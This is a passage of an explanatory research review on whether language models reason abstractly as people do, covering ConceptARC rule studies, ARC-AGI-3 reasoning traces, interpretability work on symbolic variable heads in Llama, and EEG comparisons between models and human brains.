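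One would expect a system with much Gc and little Gf to reuse ideas, but there could be other explanations. Models may lack the crystallized knowledge that Epoch's employees have of what their colleagues have already tried and what their readers want. A model might also stop at its first attempt because its training rewarded it for finishing, even if it could have found a better idea by continuing. To separate these explanations, researchers could give models the employees' background knowledge or require several different proposals before a final answer.

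Individual models also have uneven profiles. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The forum post predicts such unevenness. But both fields have plenty of data and checkable answers, so the difference may only reflect what each company chose to emphasise.

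### Which versions of the claim survive

Language models have proved new theorems and learned the rules of unfamiliar games, so they do more than retrieve stored answers.

The claim that models do worse as tasks get further from their training has better support. It held for every model in the chess study, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and for earlier models on altered alphabets. But people also reason worse with unfamiliar material, so this does not set models apart. Chase and Simon argued in 1973 that chess experts rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces. Experts lose most of that advantage when positions are random. The pupils who learned the rules of matrix problems beforehand solved about two more items than those who had not. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* makes the same point about its proposed tests, since people often fail problems designed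 so that their usual habits mislead them, and need time to adjust.

To show that models differ from people, researchers would need evidence that models' performance drops more than people's when the material changes. Few studies have tested both models and people. The performance of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did drop more than people's on altered alphabets, but by 2026 the best model solved nearly all such problems. The chess study and DRE-Bench do not settle whether changes affect models more than people.

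Models may also need far more training than people to become good at something new, which is close to what Chollet means by low intelligence. A high score alone cannot rule this out. Researchers could test it with games invented after a model's release. They would give people and models the same amount of practice and compare how quickly each improves, including on versions of the game where the strategies they just learned no longer work.

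## Whether models find the rules that people find

A solver can get the right answer to a reasoning problem in more than one way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) demonstrated this with small neural networks trained to complete patterns. Each problem gives a complete example followed by the start of a second one. With words in place of the study's arbitrary codes, a problem might be *cat pen cat hat cup*. The answer is *hat*, because the example has the form ABA. If the example were *cat pen pen*, which has the form ABB, the answer would be *cup*.

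In some of the training sets, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. A network could then solve every problem without comparing words, by checking whether the third word was an A word and, if so, choosing the A word from the last two. The networks got nearly all ordinary test problems right. But when Li and Webb made A words appear as Bs and B words as As, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

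Researchers have looked for such differences in language models by asking them to state their rules, reading the reasoning they write, and tracing the computation inside them.

### Stated rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style problems that its designers meant to be easy for people. The problems are built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved only 25 per cent of them.

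Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025. The models received the grids as rows of digits or as images and could run Python code. The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into three types. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit them.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 produced exactly this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but it relies on digits that are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule from OpenAI's o3, to remove the smallest objects, did not fit every demonstration.

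The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, as percentages of all 480 problems. The rule figures for text combine the published shares for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
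| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

With text, o3 solved about 20 percentage points more problems than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often, so accuracy alone would make o3 seem much better at finding the intended abstractions. With images, accuracy understates how well the models find them, because all three models found the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. Many of their mistakes were visual, such as misjudging the size of the grid. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49 per cent of the o3 answers they could assess and 77 per cent of Gemini's.

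People solved 73 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. Of the rules behind their correct answers that the researchers could classify, 91 per cent were intended and 4 per cent unintended. The corresponding figures for o3 with text were 73 per cent intended and 21 per cent unintended. The comparison is incomplete because the original study of people did not collect rules for wrong answers, and about 19 per cent of the rules for correct answers were missing or unclear.

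People saw the grids as coloured images, so they could not have used the digits as Gemini did. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. The share of o3's correct grids that came from unintended rules was almost the same with images (19 per cent) as with text, though o3 could use code to turn an image into numbers. Gemini's share fell from 20 per cent with text to 4 per cent with images, but the 4 per cent is just one of 28 correct grids.

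An unintended rule fits everything the solver has seen, so it is not a mistake, but it matters if it fails on new grids. The published percentages show that it often does. With text input, o3 drew the correct grid about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55 per cent of the time when it stated an unintended one. Measuring accuracy therefore exposes many unintended rules, and testing each rule on more grids should expose more.

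Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, did this with 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93 per cent of the tasks but all ten right in only 23 per cent. The model could have found unintended rules that work for only some of the grids, or it could have found the intended rules and made mistakes in applying them. A model that always found the intended rule but had a 10 per cent chance of getting each grid wrong would get all ten right in only about 35 per cent of tasks.

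Classifying the rules takes judgement. When four members of Beger's team independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent. When a model attempted the same problem three times, its rules all fell into the same class in only about 55 per cent of cases, although the overall share of rules in each class stayed stable. A model can find the intended rule on one attempt and miss it on the next, so these results describe tendencies rather than a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

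### Reasoning written during the games

Unlike a stated rule, which is a summary, a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while it works) may show where the model went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs on the public games by two models that had scored below 1 per cent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the traces with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

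The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had noted that one action turned the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. After a mistake like this, the model wasted moves on actions that made sense only in the other game.

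In other runs, a model completed a level without learning how the game worked. The first level of one game was easy enough that Opus finished it in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept returning to other possibilities and rarely turned the idea into a plan. This difference is not visible in their scores of 0.18 and 0.43 per cent.

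ARC Prize does not report how often each error occurred, or whether people who fail at the games make the same errors. People also bring habits from familiar games to new ones. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning under normal test conditions, so ARC Prize ran it in a special mode to get fuller descriptions. Its official score came from the normal mode, in which it may have reasoned differently.

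A few months later, GPT-6 Astra explicitly connected what each control did with a plan in its notes on the same benchmark, which Opus had failed to do. The model invented a shorthand for these notes, and ARC Prize prints several examples. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which the model named by their colour numbers. Another note lists the coordinates of the control for each operation. A third, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing.

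### How far to trust written reasoning

People's explanations of their own reasoning can be unreliable too, which is one reason to track eye movements as well, as Carpenter and colleagues did. Beger and colleagues used a simpler check, comparing each rule a model stated with the grid it drew. The two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it received text or images. These matches included many cases in which the grid was wrong.

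This means the rules were probably related to the answers, but it does not show that the rules produced them. A model could work out a grid in one way and then compose a rule that fits it. The answer format put the rule before the grid, but the model had already done its private reasoning by then. A stronger test would alter the written reasoning partway through and check whether the answer changed to match. Neither Beger and colleagues nor ARC Prize did this.

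Traces are more convincing when they explain a model's later behaviour. Opus wrote that it could fill targets by clicking on them, and then used its moves to click on targets. GPT-6 Astra's notes probably also influenced its play with the standard harness, which kept no private reasoning. But its best scores came from the harness that kept its private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, so the written record is least complete for the most successful runs.

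### From words to variables and back

Researchers can examine a model's internal computation instead of relying on its own account. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving some tokens more weight than others.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this knowledge to study how models complete ABA and ABB patterns. Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study of digit matrices, was one of the researchers. Their problems consist of two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made of random word fragments:

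*iac ilege iac*

*ptest yi ptest*

*ks ixe …*

The answer is *ks*. The fragments are random, so a model cannot find the answer by recalling which ones usually occur together. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95 per cent of such problems right. Yang and colleagues propose that it solves them in three steps.

In the early layers, some heads compare the last fragment of each complete example with the two before it. If one matches, they pass on its position rather than the fragment itself. The second *iac* and the second *ptest* therefore get the same label, which means roughly "same as the first item". Yang and colleagues call this label an abstract variable, here A, because it is the same whatever the fragment is.

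In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern using only these labels. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next fragment, these heads collect the labels from the ends of the two complete examples. Both labels are A, so the heads predict another A.

In the later layers, another set of heads turns the variable back into a fragment. They find the item that has the role of A in the unfinished example and retrieve *ks*. This works only if the model keeps *ks* bound to its role, and Chuderski thinks binding items to roles is the main difficulty for people.

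### Testing the mechanism by intervention

To test this account, Yang and colleagues transplanted activity from one prompt to another. The second prompt has the same fragments in the ABB pattern:

*ilege iac iac*

*yi ptest ptest*

*ixe ks …*

The answer is again *ks*, and each complete example ends with the same fragment as before. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of selected heads with their outputs from the second prompt. If a head at the end of an example carried only the fragment, the replacement should make no difference. If it carried the variable, the model should continue the first prompt as though the rule were ABB and answer *ixe*. *ixe* is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model could not get it by copying the second prompt's answer.

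They measured the effect of each replacement as

effect = lead of *ixe* over *ks* after the replacement − its lead before

The lead is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two fragments. If the replacement moved *ixe* from 4 points behind to 2 points ahead, the effect would be 6 points.

Only a small fraction of the model's 5,120 heads had a clear effect, and these were in the predicted layers and positions. A similar test, which kept the rule but swapped the last two fragments, identified the heads that retrieve the answer. Yang and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them before the probability fell as far.

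The researchers repeated the main analysis on 12 more models. The nine newer models, including the original one, solved the problems almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. Four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, did poorly, and the researchers found no robust evidence that they had the heads that create variables. The three steps also appeared in simple letter-string and verbal analogies, though verbal analogies depended partly on different heads.

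This is strong evidence that models can reason with variables, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and got the predicted effect. But the task is simple. Psychologists reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can learn such rules. The model only has to recognise which of two patterns applies, whereas someone solving an ARC puzzle has to find a rule among countless possibilities. The variables were also not perfectly abstract, since the heads' output retained some information about the particular fragments.

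A model can also have the mechanism and still score badly. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three steps in three families of models and found that they were operating well before accuracy was high. With a single example in the prompt, accuracy was 17 per cent, but copying in activity from a run with a different number of examples raised it to 88 per cent.

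Li and Webb's experiments with small networks suggest where such mechanisms come from. The researchers replaced a network's internal label for one rule with the label for another and counted how often the answer changed to match. With two rules, the answer changed 5 per cent of the time when the vocabulary had 100 words and almost every time when it had 500 or more. With ten rules and 100 words, it changed 95 per cent of the time. Even a network without attention heads developed such labels. More varied training data can therefore lead a network to form abstractions, and not just to store more answers.

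For puzzles closer to ARC, the internal evidence is weaker. Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal states on different tasks and found that they clustered mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object. The states for two tasks with the same operation were closer together than those for two tasks with different operations in up to 73 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. When tasks were compared by the human concept they illustrate, such as inside and outside, the figure in the same layer was about 65 per cent. They did not alter these states, so their results do not show whether the model uses the groupings to solve the tasks.

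### Comparisons with brain activity

Pinier and colleagues investigated whether a model's internal states resemble what happens in a person's brain, which none of the experiments above shows. They used the eight sequence patterns on which they had compared people's and models' accuracy. People saw each pattern as a row of icons with the last one missing, and chose the missing icon from four options. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG) while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The models, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters, received the same problems in words.

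A brain recording and a model's internal numbers have no common unit, so Pinier and colleagues compared them indirectly, through the differences between patterns. They averaged the EEG from the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze settled on each icon, then calculated how much the averages differed for each of the 28 pairs of patterns. They calculated the same 28 differences from one layer of each model, chosen without reference to the EEG, and correlated the two sets.

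For electrodes at the front of the head, the correlation averaged 0.61 across the eight models. The researchers tried all 40,320 ways of matching the human patterns to the model patterns, and only 1 per cent gave a result at least as strong. The correlation was 0.16 for the moments before people pressed a button and 0.02 for rest periods before each problem. For individuals it was 0.19, much weaker than for the group average, partly because averaging removes much of the noise in EEG recordings.

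This kind of correlation shows that patterns that are similar for the models also tend to be similar in the brain recordings, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is the number of distinct icons in each pattern, which is two in AAABAAAB and four in both ABABCDCD and ABCDDCBA. If the brain and model measures both reflected only this number, the last two patterns would be similar and the first different in both, and the measures would correlate without reflecting any reasoning. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such visual explanations. How long people looked at the icons also varied with the brain measure and may explain some of the correlation.

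The match with the brain also does not depend on solving the problems well. Phi-4 scored barely above chance, yet its differences, like every other model's, correlated positively with the human ones when averaged over the whole head. A model can apparently represent the patterns in a partly human-like way without being able to use them to choose the answer. Pinier and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish that people and models reason by the same mechanism.

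### Different processes, same ability

People do not all solve reasoning tests the same way either. On Raven's matrices, some construct the answer and others eliminate options, but psychologists score both on the same scale. This is a concern when the strategy changes what the score predicts, as it did among the low-scoring Navy recruits who took shortcuts.

By the same reasoning, a test can measure the same ability in two solvers that use different methods, provided both methods work on the same range of new problems. Some of Li and Webb's networks created variables as large language models do but applied the rule through a different internal operation. They still handled new words correctly, so it is reasonable to credit them with the same ability on this task. Other networks lacked that ability because they had learned only which role each word usually had, although they scored just as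 well on ordinary tests.

The process still matters under this criterion, because researchers can never test a solver on every problem, and knowing its process helps them predict how it will do on the rest. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the area it spanned, which works because the other shapes cover parts of the bottom one. Anyone who reads this rule can see that it would fail if a shape higher in the stack were hollow, but accuracy on the puzzle's test grids could never reveal this, because the rule gives the right answer on all of them.

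To show that a model uses the same process as people, researchers would have to find corresponding steps in both and show that interfering with a step has corresponding effects. Yang and colleagues could intervene on Llama because Meta publishes its weights, but outsiders cannot do the same with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI keeps its weights private.
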